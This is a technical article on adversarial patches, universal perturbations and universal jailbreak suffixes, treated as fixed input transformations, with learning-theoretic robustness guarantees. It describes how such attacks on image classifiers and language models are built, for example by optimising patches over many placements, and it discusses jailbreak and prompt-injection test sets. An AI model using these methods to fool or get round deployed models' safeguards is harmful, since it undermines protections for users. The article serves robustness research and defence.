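# Adversarial patches and universal suffixes as fixed input transformations, and what this model misses about adaptive attackers

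## Attacks fixed in advance and attacks that adapt

In a test-time attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained machine-learning model, without changing the model itself, to make it give a wrong output or a particular output the attacker wants. The input may be an image, a recording or a piece of text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes such attacks as evasion and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. Early research dealt with spam filters and with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a list (banana, toaster, stop sign). *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the field's shift since then towards large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

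In the classic form of the attack, the attacker works on one input at a time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, point out that each new image then requires solving a new optimisation problem with full knowledge of the classifier. They asked whether a single change could work on nearly all images. Such an attack is fixed, meaning that the attacker chooses it before seeing the individual input and applies it unchanged to every input.

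### Patches, perturbations and suffixes

An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image, often printable, that an attacker designs to make a vision model err wherever the patch appears. In the standard example, from *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and a classifier labelled the photograph "banana". When they laid a small, conspicuous printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster". They had optimised the sticker over many images, placing it at random positions, sizes and angles, so that the background would not matter.

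A universal perturbation is a single pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker adds to every image to cause errors on most of them. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' version, the pattern covers the whole image and is so faint that people hardly notice it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a physical counterpart, a transparent sticker on the camera lens. Small opaque dots on the sticker appear as translucent blotches in every photo the camera takes.

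A universal suffix is a single text string that changes a language model's behaviour when added to many different prompts. For example, someone might copy a line of odd-looking text from a forum and paste it after any question they ask a chatbot. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier, related attack, the "universal trigger", which can go at the start or end of a text. The paper presents it as a text version of the universal perturbation for images.

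An attack is "universal" if the same change works on most inputs, and "fixed" if the attacker chooses the change in advance, whether or not it works. The visible effect of a fixed attack can vary. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studies a small scratch on a camera lens that produces a streak only when a bright light strikes the damaged spot. The attack is still fixed because the attacker makes the scratch once and does not adjust it as the scene changes.

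### What the attacker knows

Whether a model withstands attack depends on the assumed attacker. Security researchers call the description of that attacker a threat model, and it typically covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). For fixed attacks, it must also specify whether the attacker chooses the attack before or after the input appears.

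Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate how any small change to an input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access has neither, and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the scores the model gives to each possible class or word from those who see only the final answer. NIST adds gray-box access for cases between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

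"Black-box" also covers attackers who never interact with the target while preparing the attack. Brown and colleagues built one of their patches on four classifiers and tested it on a held-out fifth. They were relying on transfer, the tendency of an attack to keep working on models it wasn't built on. Making a fixed attack can therefore require very different access from using it. Wallace and colleagues built their triggers with white-box access, but using a finished trigger requires no access to the target's internals.

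### Two meanings of "adaptive"

"Adaptive" can mean input-adaptive, which describes an attacker who chooses the change after seeing the particular input. *Adversarial camera stickers* uses "adapt" in this sense when it contrasts standard attacks, which can adapt the change to a specific image, with a lens sticker, whose maker must choose a single change for all images.

In the other usage, an attacker adapts to the defence, meaning whatever the developer has done to make the model harder to fool. This attacker is called a defence-adaptive attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves "adaptive" for attacks constructed after the defence is fully specified, and with knowledge of it. This is the usual sense in work on testing defences, where *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls such attacks the de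 facto standard.

The same attacker can count as adaptive under one usage and non-adaptive under the other. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey of attacks on software that identifies people by voice, defines a non-adaptive attacker as one who knows nothing about the defence. Someone who computes a new distortion for each recording but knows nothing about the defence is therefore non-adaptive by the survey's definition, though adaptive by the one in the lens-sticker work.

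The two abilities are independent, and all combinations of them occur. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) likewise classifies attacks separately by how widely a change applies and by what the attacker knows.

| | Attacker does not take the defence into account | Attacker designs the attack against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed: one change for every input** | A patch downloaded from the internet and stuck up in front of a system its maker never studied | A universal patch optimised against a known model with its defence in place |
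| **Input-adaptive: a new change for each input** | A standard image-by-image attack, run with its default settings on a defended model | An image-by-image attack rewritten to get round the particular defence |

The top right cell tends to be overlooked when the single word "adaptive" covers both kinds of adaptation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defended a network by retraining it on images that carried universal perturbations, then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. The new pattern was adapted to the defence but not to any individual test image. The bottom left cell also describes real attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that even strong off-the-shelf attacks come with settings that suit older defences and may work badly or fail against a new one.

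Some cases don't fit neatly into the table. NIST treats knowledge of the defence as part of white-box access, but an attacker may have the model's parameters and not know about a filter that the developer has put in front of it. An attack can also be partly fixed. For the retraining images in their experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the direction of the pattern the same but set its strength separately for each image.

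Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, broaden the word's meaning further. They call an attack "adapted" if its maker tailored it to a defence beforehand, and "self-adaptive" if it adjusts itself during the attack based on how the model and its defences respond. Their own attacks are also input-adaptive, because they search for an altered version of a given image, but an attack can learn from responses without being input-adaptive. For example, an attacker could use a thousand queries to improve one patch and then print it, and the patch would be a fixed attack from then on.

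Learning theory uses the terms "adaptive" and "oblivious" for a different distinction. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares an adversary who sees a data sample before corrupting it with one who does not, and proves that the difference matters little to a learner who can collect a larger sample. This does not settle whether seeing the input helps someone attack a trained classifier. The learner's defense is to collect more data than the task needs and use a random subset of it, but a trained classifier given a single photograph has no larger sample to draw from.

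### Stored attacks and success rates

A static test set is a collection of known attacks that a tester replays unchanged against a new defence. Nasr and colleagues say that developers commonly use such sets to test language models' defences against jailbreaks (prompts with which a user gets a model to do something its developer has ruled out) and prompt injections (instructions that a third party plants in material the model will read). The prompts worked on some earlier model when they were published, but nobody rewrote them to target the new defence.

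A static test set differs from a collection of fixed attacks. It uses the same attacks against every defence, whereas a fixed attack stays the same across inputs but can be redesigned for each defence. A stored prompt may well have originally been an input-adaptive attack, written for one request and one model. A good score on a static test set is therefore weak evidence even about fixed attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue that withstanding attackers who are unaware of the defence is the bare minimum and suggests nothing about how the defence will fare later.

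Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, inputs or tasks on which an attack reaches its goal, but they define success quite differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a "fooling ratio", the proportion of images whose label changes under the perturbation. By this definition, an image counts as fooled even if the perturbation changes a wrong label to the right one. Brown and colleagues paste the patch at random places on random images, with the narrower goal of making the classifier output a particular class chosen by the attacker. In their question-answering tests, Wallace and colleagues count a success only if the model's answer exactly matches the one the attacker chose.

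Chatbot replies often have no label to compare against, so somebody has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that researchers now commonly use another language model for this. They add that many of these automatic judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that do not measure the same thing. Readers therefore need to know what a study counted as a success to interpret its success rate.

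### Why an attacker might settle for a fixed attack

An attacker who sees the input first can do at least as well as one limited to a fixed attack, since they could always ignore the input and use the fixed attack anyway. Often, though, the attacker has to use a fixed attack because a printed object cannot change. NIST describes stickers on road signs, which nobody can redesign for each approaching car, and eyeglass frames whose printed pattern misleads face recognition. The frames show that "fixed" is always relative to some range of inputs. As Brown and colleagues remark, the frames were fitted to one wearer's face, so the design stays the same across photographs of that person but changes for a different wearer.

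The attacker may also have to act without seeing the input. Brown and colleagues stress that the maker of a patch need not know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in the scene. Wallace and colleagues imagine a similar situation with text, in which an attacker edits a web page so that a search engine or home assistant draws a false answer from it. This attacker cannot know how the next user will phrase the question.

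Fixed attacks can also be reused. *CD-UAP* (2020), a paper on universal perturbations, counts computing them in advance as a practical advantage. Applying one to a new image takes a simple addition and no further search. Other people can also use a finished patch or string. Brown and colleagues expect patches to spread over the internet for others to print, and Wallace and colleagues make the same point about triggers, which anyone can use without the skill or model access needed to make them. This may be the most worrying property of fixed attacks for a defender, because the number of attackers no longer depends on the number of people able to design an attack.

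Fixing an attack in advance has drawbacks for the attacker. Brown and colleagues observe that a patch that has to work on any image and at any position must be considerably larger than a change made for one image at one spot. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* criticizes lens stickers for leaving the same mark on every frame, where anyone who looks at the pictures can find it. *CD-UAP* points out that an ordinary universal perturbation does not let the attacker choose which classes of object it affects. An attacker who can wait for the input will often have good reason to do so.

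### What a guarantee would have to cover

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, mainly study how to train a model that still works when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. They model this difference mathematically as transformations, which are rules that turn any input into an altered input. This model also covers fixed attacks, where the attacker commits to a transformation without knowing the future inputs. Their examples are adversarial patches, universal perturbations and attack prompts for language models. They prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can find a classifier that does nearly as well as possible against the worst transformation in a given collection.

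This guarantee holds for the worst transformation in the collection, so it holds even if the attacker studies the finished classifier before choosing one. It covers the whole top row of the table above, provided the attacker's transformation belongs to the collection the learner prepared for. It does not cover the bottom row, and Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their model is less general than the usual one, in which the attacker picks a change for each input.

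How much that leaves open depends on the collection. Suppose an attacker has two stickers, one that fools a camera only by day and one that fools it only at night. Either sticker alone fails about half the time, but an attacker who can check whether it is day or night before choosing always succeeds. With other collections, seeing the input first may barely help. An attacker who knows the defence can also look for a change outside the collection. When does a guarantee against fixed attacks also hold against attackers who adapt?

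## How patches and suffixes are written as transformations

To compare the two kinds of attacker, we need to state exactly what each may do and when. Montasser and colleagues do so by writing the attacker's choice as a function. Let $x$ be an input, such as the list of brightness values of an image's pixels, and let $y$ be its correct label, which in their theory takes one of two values. Pairs $(x,y)$ are drawn at random from a distribution $D$ that the learner does not know. A classifier $h$ gives each input $x$ a label $h(x)$. Each transformation $T$ turns $x$ into an altered input $T(x)$ of the same kind, and the set $\mathcal{T}$ contains all the transformations the attacker may choose from.

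### The two risks

A fixed attacker picks one $T$ from the set before any test input arrives. Every input then passes through that $T$ on its way to the classifier. The fixed-transformation risk is the highest error rate that an attacker can cause in this way:

$$R_{\text{fix}}(h)=\sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl(h(T(x))\neq y\bigr)$$

The symbol "sup", for supremum, means the largest value that any choice of $T$ gives, or the limit that the values approach if no choice reaches it.

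In the more usual model, a function $U$ lists the altered versions $U(x)$ that the attacker may substitute for each input $x$. The attacker sees $x$ first and then takes the worst item on its list. The resulting error rate is the pointwise robust risk:

$$R_{\text{pt}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Bigl(\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}\{h(z)\neq y\}\Bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over inputs, which gives the error rate. The formulas differ only in the order of the attacker's choice and the average. In the first, the choice is outside the average, so the attacker must use a single $T$ for all inputs, while in the second it is inside, so the attacker chooses separately for each input. For a fair comparison, $U(x)$ should contain exactly the results $T(x)$ for all $T$ in $\mathcal{T}$, so that both attackers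 have the same alterations available.

Both risks count every wrong answer, including those on images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Neither records which wrong answer the classifier gave, although the maker of the toaster sticker specifically wanted the label "toaster". *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten ready-made patches for testing image classifiers, and reports both the classifier's accuracy with the patch in place and the share of images that receive the patch's intended label. On three classifiers trained to resist attacks, the patches lowered accuracy but almost never produced the intended label. The fixed-transformation risk would reflect the lost accuracy but not the attacker's failure to produce that label.

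The formulas apply to chatbots if $h$ is the chatbot together with a judge who sorts each reply into "refuses" or "complies", and $y$ is the behaviour the developer wants for the prompt.

### Perturbations and patches

A universal perturbation adds the same list of numbers $u$ to every image:

$$T_u(x)=x+u$$

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, write it in this form and limit the overall size of $u$ so that the image's content stays the same. The transformation set then contains one map for each $u$ within the limit.

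A patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them. Its description needs a mask $M$, which is 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and a content $p$, which gives the patch's own pixel values:

$$T_{M,p}(x)=(1-M)\,x+M\,p$$

The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. For example, in a 2×2 greyscale image with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a patch could cover the right-hand column with a white pixel above a black one.

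| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image $x$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mask $M$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Content $p$ | any | 1.0 | any | 0.0 |
| Result $T(x)$ | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The same patch turns a second image, (0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3), into (0.5, 1.0, 0.7, 0.0). It raises the top right pixel by 0.1 in the first image and by 0.9 in the second, so the size of the change depends on the image. In practice, a patch covers a small part of the image. Pintor and colleagues use patches of 50 by 50 pixels on images of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area. *LaVAN* (2018), an early paper on visible patches, uses patches that cover about 2%.

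### Are these maps linear?

Montasser and colleagues write that adversarial patches and attack prompts "can be represented with linear transformations". This matters because they prove an especially strong learning result for linear maps. A linear map multiplies the input by a fixed matrix, so it always sends an all-zero input to an all-zero output. The patch above is not linear, because it turns the all-black image (0, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding a nonzero perturbation $u$ is not linear either, since it turns the black image into $u$.

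Both maps are affine, meaning they multiply by a matrix and then add a constant. For the patch, the matrix deletes the covered pixels and the constant fills in the new ones. Montasser and colleagues evidently use "linear" loosely, because their list of linear transformations includes adding any noise fixed in advance. Other items on the list, such as rotating or shifting a picture, are strictly linear, since each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones.

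A standard device turns any affine map into a linear one. Append to every image a fifth coordinate that always equals 1. The patch then becomes a single matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.9\\0.4\\0.6\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\1\\0.4\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The last column of the matrix holds the patch's content, and multiplying that column by the extra coordinate adds the content to the input. With this addition, the published statement is correct for patches and perturbations. The correction changes the theory little, because the classifiers in the linear result apply a linear step and then an arbitrary function, which can absorb an added constant.

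### A suffix on a padded block

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, so a prompt of $n$ tokens becomes a block of numbers with $n$ rows. A suffix of $m$ tokens adds $m$ rows at the bottom. This is a problem because a transformation must return the same kind of object it received, and the block has grown.

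Padding lets the patch formula describe suffixes too. Every prompt gets a block with the same number of rows, and the unused rows are filled with zeros. The suffix overwrites some of these empty rows, so the mask selects those rows and the suffix's embeddings are the content. Unlike an image patch, a suffix covers only padding, so the whole original prompt remains intact.

The empty rows should come before the prompt so that one affine map can append the suffix to prompts of different lengths. Suppose the block has six rows and the suffix consists of two tokens, $s$ and $t$. If prompts start in the first row, a two-token prompt needs the suffix in rows three and four, but a three-token prompt needs it in rows four and five, so no single mask fits both. If every prompt instead ends in row four, the results are $(0,0,a,b,s,t)$ and $(0,a,b,c,s,t)$. The suffix then always occupies the last two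 rows, and the same affine map works for all prompts of up to four tokens. Adding a constant coordinate makes this map linear too.

The set of such maps is finite but enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different suffixes of 20 tokens.

This construction omits the position of each token in the text, which language models also use. Here $s$ is the third token when it follows the shorter prompt and the fourth when it follows the longer one, so the model processes it slightly differently in the two cases. The construction still holds if the position information is treated as part of the classifier $h$ and not of $T$. Tokenization is harder to account for, because adding characters to the end of a text can change how its last word splits into tokens. When that happens, joining two texts is not the same as stacking two blocks.

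Length raises a more practical problem. For binary strings, Montasser and colleagues consider only transformations that preserve the input's length, and they note that their guarantee does not cover a learner that must handle lengths missing from the training data. Padding makes all prompts formally the same length, but it gives no reason to expect a model trained on short prompts to withstand the same suffix after a long one.

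### One printed patch, many transformations

The mask formula fixes the patch's position in the image, but a printed patch appears at a different position, size and angle in every photograph. Brown and colleagues therefore define a patch operator $A(p,x,l,t)$, which rotates and rescales the patch $p$ according to $t$, then pastes it into the image $x$ at location $l$. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives a formula for this operator using a mask centred on $l$. For fixed $p$, $l$ and $t$, the operator is an affine map of the kind above, written $T_{p,l,t}$. Moving the camera changes $l$ and $t$, and therefore the map, so a printed patch corresponds to a family of transformations, each with a probability.

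Brown and colleagues look for the patch that does best on average over this family:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\,\log \Pr\bigl(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\Pr(\hat y\mid\cdot)$ is the probability the classifier gives that label. The average is over training images and patch locations, rotations and sizes. A high probability on one image can't offset probabilities near zero on many others, because the logarithm penalises those heavily.

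The averaging, called expectation over transformation, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Earlier image-by-image attacks often stopped working after a small change of angle. Athalye and colleagues optimised the altered image for a distribution of changes that might happen to it between the attacker's printer and the classifier. For flat images, these changes have the form $t(x)=Ax+b$ and include rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, scaling by a factor between 0.9 and 1.4, shifts, noise, and slight lightening or darkening. For solid objects, $x$ is the colour pattern on the surface and $t$ produces a picture of the object from a random viewpoint.

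To test whether such simulated changes resemble real ones closely enough, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern meant to make a classifier output "rifle", and photographed it 100 times from many sides. The classifier output "rifle" for 82 of the photographs. It output "espresso" for 59 of 100 photographs of a baseball with a pattern meant to produce that label. The researchers describe their model of light, camera and printer as a crude approximation, so an attacker evidently does not need an exact one. They also note that the method guarantees nothing for views outside the chosen distribution, and that a wider distribution generally requires a larger change to the object.

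Unlike the turtle pattern, which works for one object seen in many ways, a universal perturbation works for many images, but only if it reaches the classifier intact. Xu and Singh rotated perturbations at random by up to 20 degrees before adding them to images, and counted how many rotated versions still fooled the network on a required share of images. No rotated version of a standard perturbation did, compared with 93.2% of those of a perturbation optimised for both images and rotations. In their threat model, the weather or a noisy transmission distorts the perturbation $u$ before it reaches the classifier, which receives $x+\tau(u)$, where $\tau$ is the distortion. Each distortion gives another map of the form "$x$ plus a constant". As with Brown and colleagues' patch, the attacker commits to one design, and the map applied to the input is drawn at random from a family.

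Where does this leave the fixed-transformation risk, which considers one $T$ at a time? If the location and angle of the patch have nothing to do with what else is in the picture, the answer is simple. The patch's overall error rate is an average of the error rates of its separate placements, and an average cannot exceed the largest value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{l,t}\,\Pr_{(x,y)}\bigl(h(T_{p,l,t}(x))\neq y\bigr)\ \le\ \sup_{l,t}\,\Pr_{(x,y)}\bigl(h(T_{p,l,t}(x))\neq y\bigr)$$

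If $\mathcal{T}$ contains all the placements, the right-hand side is at most $R_{\text{fix}}(h)$, so a classifier with a low fixed-transformation risk also has a low risk from the printed patch.

The argument fails when the placement depends on the scene. A sticker on a stop sign appears wherever the sign does and grows as the car approaches. Suppose a patch fools a classifier on one half of all images when it lands on the left, and on the other half when it lands on the right. Either position alone works half the time, as does a random one, just as with the day and night stickers. But if the sign's position happens to put the patch on the harmful side in every image, the error rate is 100%, even though the attacker has not looked at any of the images. The general definition can still describe this as one transformation, since $T$ may be any function of the image, including one that first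 finds the sign. However, such a function is not affine, and a set of only fixed placements does not include it.

### When the patch hides the object

Montasser and colleagues assume that a transformation never changes the correct label, so $y$ is still correct for $T(x)$. A patch can violate this assumption by covering the thing that the label describes. For example, the four-pixel image (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6) differs from (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3) only in the right-hand column, and the patch turns both into (0.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0.0). If the two images belong to different classes, no classifier can label both correctly after the patch, and if they are equally common, every classifier is wrong at least half the time. Under the formula, these errors count against the classifier, even though the patch has removed the information needed for a correct answer.

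Experimenters have tried to separate the two effects. The *LaVAN* experiments placed patches near the corners of the image, where they were least likely to cover the main object. Pintor and colleagues compared their optimised patches with random ones that covered just as many pixels. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, simulated patches at various angles and distances in three dimensions. They found that patches worked better when they looked larger, which they attribute partly to a greater chance of hiding the object.

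The right label can also be in doubt when the object remains in full view. Brown and colleagues observe that photographs often contain several items but only one label counts as correct, so a classifier must learn to pick the most conspicuous item. If someone puts a picture of a toaster next to a banana, "toaster" is a reasonable label. Their optimised patch does not look like a real toaster, which makes "banana" easier to defend as the only right answer. The same issue arises with prompts, where a suffix of meaningless characters leaves the request unchanged, but a suffix that withdrew the request would change what counts as a good reply.

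Unavoidable errors also weaken a guarantee that a classifier does nearly as well as possible. If one patch in the set hides the object in a tenth of all pictures, even the lowest possible error may be high, and a classifier can meet the guarantee while being too inaccurate to be useful.

### Light, lenses and file formats

The word "affine" has two uses in this literature. Pintor and colleagues use it to describe how a patch moves across the picture, by rotation and shifting. Lennon and colleagues model a patch on a wall seen from the side using perspective, which divides each point's coordinates by its distance from the camera, so that a square can appear as a trapezium. This movement of points is not affine. From any given viewpoint, however, the pixels of the photograph are still weighted sums of the patch's pixels plus a background, so the map on images is affine, which is the sense that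 matters for Montasser and colleagues. Perspective therefore adds members to the family of transformations. Some of these are harmless, since attack success in the simulations fell steeply once a patch had turned about 60 degrees away from the camera.

Brightness is harder to model. Athalye and colleagues model lighting by multiplying pixel values by factors from 0.5 to 2 and adding to them. Doubling the four-pixel image gives (0.4, 1.8, 0.8, 1.2), but a pixel can't be brighter than white, so the camera records (0.4, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0). This cut-off is not affine. It also affects universal perturbations whenever $u$ would push a nearly white pixel past the limit. Many cameras also set their exposure by the whole scene, so a bright patch can darken pixels it doesn't cover. JPEG compression then rounds the values in a way that depends on the picture. Xu and Singh optimise the perturbation against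 random mixtures of simple changes in colour and shape, rather than modelling each such effect. They report that it then also withstands changes absent from the optimisation, such as fog and JPEG compression.

These effects make the attack nonlinear, but the threat model still covers it because it allows any map from inputs to inputs. Montasser and colleagues also treat transformations computed by a neural network, though learning then requires more training examples as the network grows. But if $\mathcal{T}$ leaves out automatic exposure, the guarantee does not apply to photographs from a camera that uses it.

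## What can be guaranteed against a known set of transformations

Suppose the defender has specified a set $\mathcal{T}$ that contains the attacker's transformation. The defender must still use a limited supply of clean examples to train a classifier that withstands every transformation in the set. Montasser and colleagues work out how many examples this takes, which depends on how varied the available classifiers are.

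### VC dimension and proper learners

A learner receives $m$ labelled examples from $D$ and returns a classifier. The classifier's error should be within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error in a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. The learner may miss this target with probability at most $\delta$, since a random sample is occasionally unrepresentative.

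A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning one of two labels to each point, it contains a classifier that produces those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, classifiers on a line that label points positive to the right of some cut-off and negative to the left can give a single point either label. With two points, none of these classifiers can label the left one positive and the right one negative, so the VC dimension is 1.

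A class that shatters large sets can fit almost any labels, so a good fit on a small sample is weak evidence about future inputs. Without an attacker, learning a class of VC dimension $d$ takes on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, the divisor is $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$.

A proper learner must return a classifier from $\mathcal{H}$, while an improper learner may return something outside it, such as the majority vote of several members. The restriction to $\mathcal{H}$ can be a severe handicap when there is an attacker. It matters little without one, because the learner can choose the member with the fewest errors on the sample.

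### Training against the worst transformation

The most direct method is to apply every transformation to the training sample, record each classifier's error rate under its worst transformation, and choose the classifier for which this number is smallest:

$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}\{h(T(x_i))\neq y_i\}$$

This is a proper learner. Let OPT be the lowest fixed-transformation risk in the class, and let $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$ be the class of all combinations "apply $T$, then classify with $h$". Montasser and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.1) that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

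$$R_{\text{fix}}(\hat h)\le \mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever}\quad m\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(v+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Bigr)$$

Here $v$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$, and $C$ is a constant that is the same for every problem.

The proof treats each combination of $h$ and $T$ as a single classifier that acts on clean inputs. Standard theory then guarantees that, with enough examples, the error rates of all combinations on the sample are simultaneously within $\varepsilon$ of their true error rates. The true worst-case error of $\hat h$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ above its worst-case error on the sample. On the sample, $\hat h$ does at least as well as the best classifier in the class, whose worst-case error there is at most $\varepsilon$ above OPT. The total excess is at most $2\varepsilon$, and increasing the number of examples by a constant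 factor reduces this bound to $\varepsilon$.

A defender who knows $T$ can apply it to clean inputs, so there is no need to collect attacked ones. A learner that must do well on $k$ unrelated distributions, and must sample from each, needs a number of examples proportional to $k$. The bound for $k$ known transformations is much smaller, because the composed VC dimension is at most of order $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})+\log k$. This follows from counting labellings. On $m$ points, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(em/d)^d$ different labellings, so with $k$ transformations the total is at most $k\,(em/d)^d$. Shattering the points takes $2^m$ labellings, which soon exceeds that total as $m$ grows.

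The logarithm is manageable even for enormous sets. There are about $10^{94}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 312. For a digital patch of 50 by 50 pixels, with three colours and 256 levels of each, the content contributes 60,000 to the logarithm, and the possible positions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels add 15.

### Where proper learners fall short

The composed class can have a much larger VC dimension than $\mathcal{H}$. For any number $k$, Montasser and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 whose composition with certain transformations has VC dimension at least $k$. Every proper learner then needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension of the composed class (Theorem 2.2).

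When $k=100$, there are 300 points, of which only 200 ever occur, all with the label "positive". Each set $P$ of 100 points has its own transformation $T_P$, which sends the 300 points to new locations that no other transformation uses. Each $P$ also has a classifier $h_P$, which outputs "negative" where $T_P$ sends the points in $P$ and "positive" everywhere else. If $P$ is the set of points that never occur, $h_P$ makes no mistakes under any transformation.

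A learner with 100 examples has seen at most 100 of the points that occur. At least 200 points remain unseen, and it cannot tell which 100 of them never occur. It must return some $h_Q$, and on average at least half the points in $Q$ do occur. An attacker who applies $T_Q$ then causes errors on at least 50 of the 200 occurring points, a quarter of all inputs. (The printed proof uses $T_P$ at this step, under which $h_Q$ makes no errors, but the stated bound follows with $T_Q$.)

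An improper learner avoids this problem here. No two classifiers in the class output "negative" at the same location, so the majority vote of any three is positive everywhere and always correct. This vote is outside the class because every member outputs "negative" somewhere.

### Linear maps and shared weights

For linear transformations, Montasser and colleagues state a much better bound (Lemma 2.3). Suppose each classifier multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ and passes the result to a function $f$. Then

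$$h(T(x))=f(W(Tx))=f((WT)x)$$

and $WT$ is just another matrix. If the class allows every matrix as its first step, applying $T$ beforehand produces nothing new, so $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T})\le\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})$ even for infinitely many transformations. The lemma as printed lets $f$ be any function at all, which would make the VC dimension infinite and the bound empty. The argument works equally well when $f$ comes from a fixed family, such as the later layers of a network, and this is the useful reading.

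Montasser and colleagues add that the lemma covers convolutional networks, residual networks and Transformers. Its proof does not support this. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the image, so its matrix repeats the same few weights in every row. Multiplying such a matrix by $T$ usually destroys the repetition. For three pixels and a filter with weights $(a,b)$, a mask that blanks the first pixel gives

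$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b&0\\0&a&b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&b&0\\0&a&b\end{pmatrix}$$

Unless $a=0$, no single filter produces the matrix on the right.

The conclusion can fail along with the proof. Consider a tiny convolutional network for two-pixel images that multiplies both pixels by one shared weight $w$, adds the results and answers "positive" if the total is at least zero. Its answer depends only on $w$ and the sum of the pixels. Two images whose sums have the same sign always get the same label, two with opposite signs never both get "negative", and an image whose sum is zero always gets "positive". The VC dimension is therefore 1. Now add two masks, each of which keeps one pixel and blanks the other:

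| Pixel kept | Weight $w$ | Label of (1, 1) | Label of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | positive | positive |
| First | −1 | negative | negative |
| Second | 1 | positive | negative |
| Second | −1 | negative | positive |

The composed class produces all four labellings of two points, so its VC dimension is at least 2. The dimension rises from 1 to $n$ when inputs have $n$ pixels and every linear transformation is available.

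The lemma holds for a network whose first layer connects every input to every unit with free weights. Transformers multiply each token's embedding by the same matrices, so they share weights much as convolutional networks do. For patches and suffixes on networks that share weights, the defender can use the bound for finite sets, which still gives a guarantee but requires extra examples.

### Playing an ordinary learner against the transformations

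The direct method searches over all classifiers and transformations together, but most developers have only a standard training procedure that fits a model to labelled data. If some classifier in the class is perfect under every transformation, the developer can use that standard procedure by adding every transformed copy of every example to the training data and training once.

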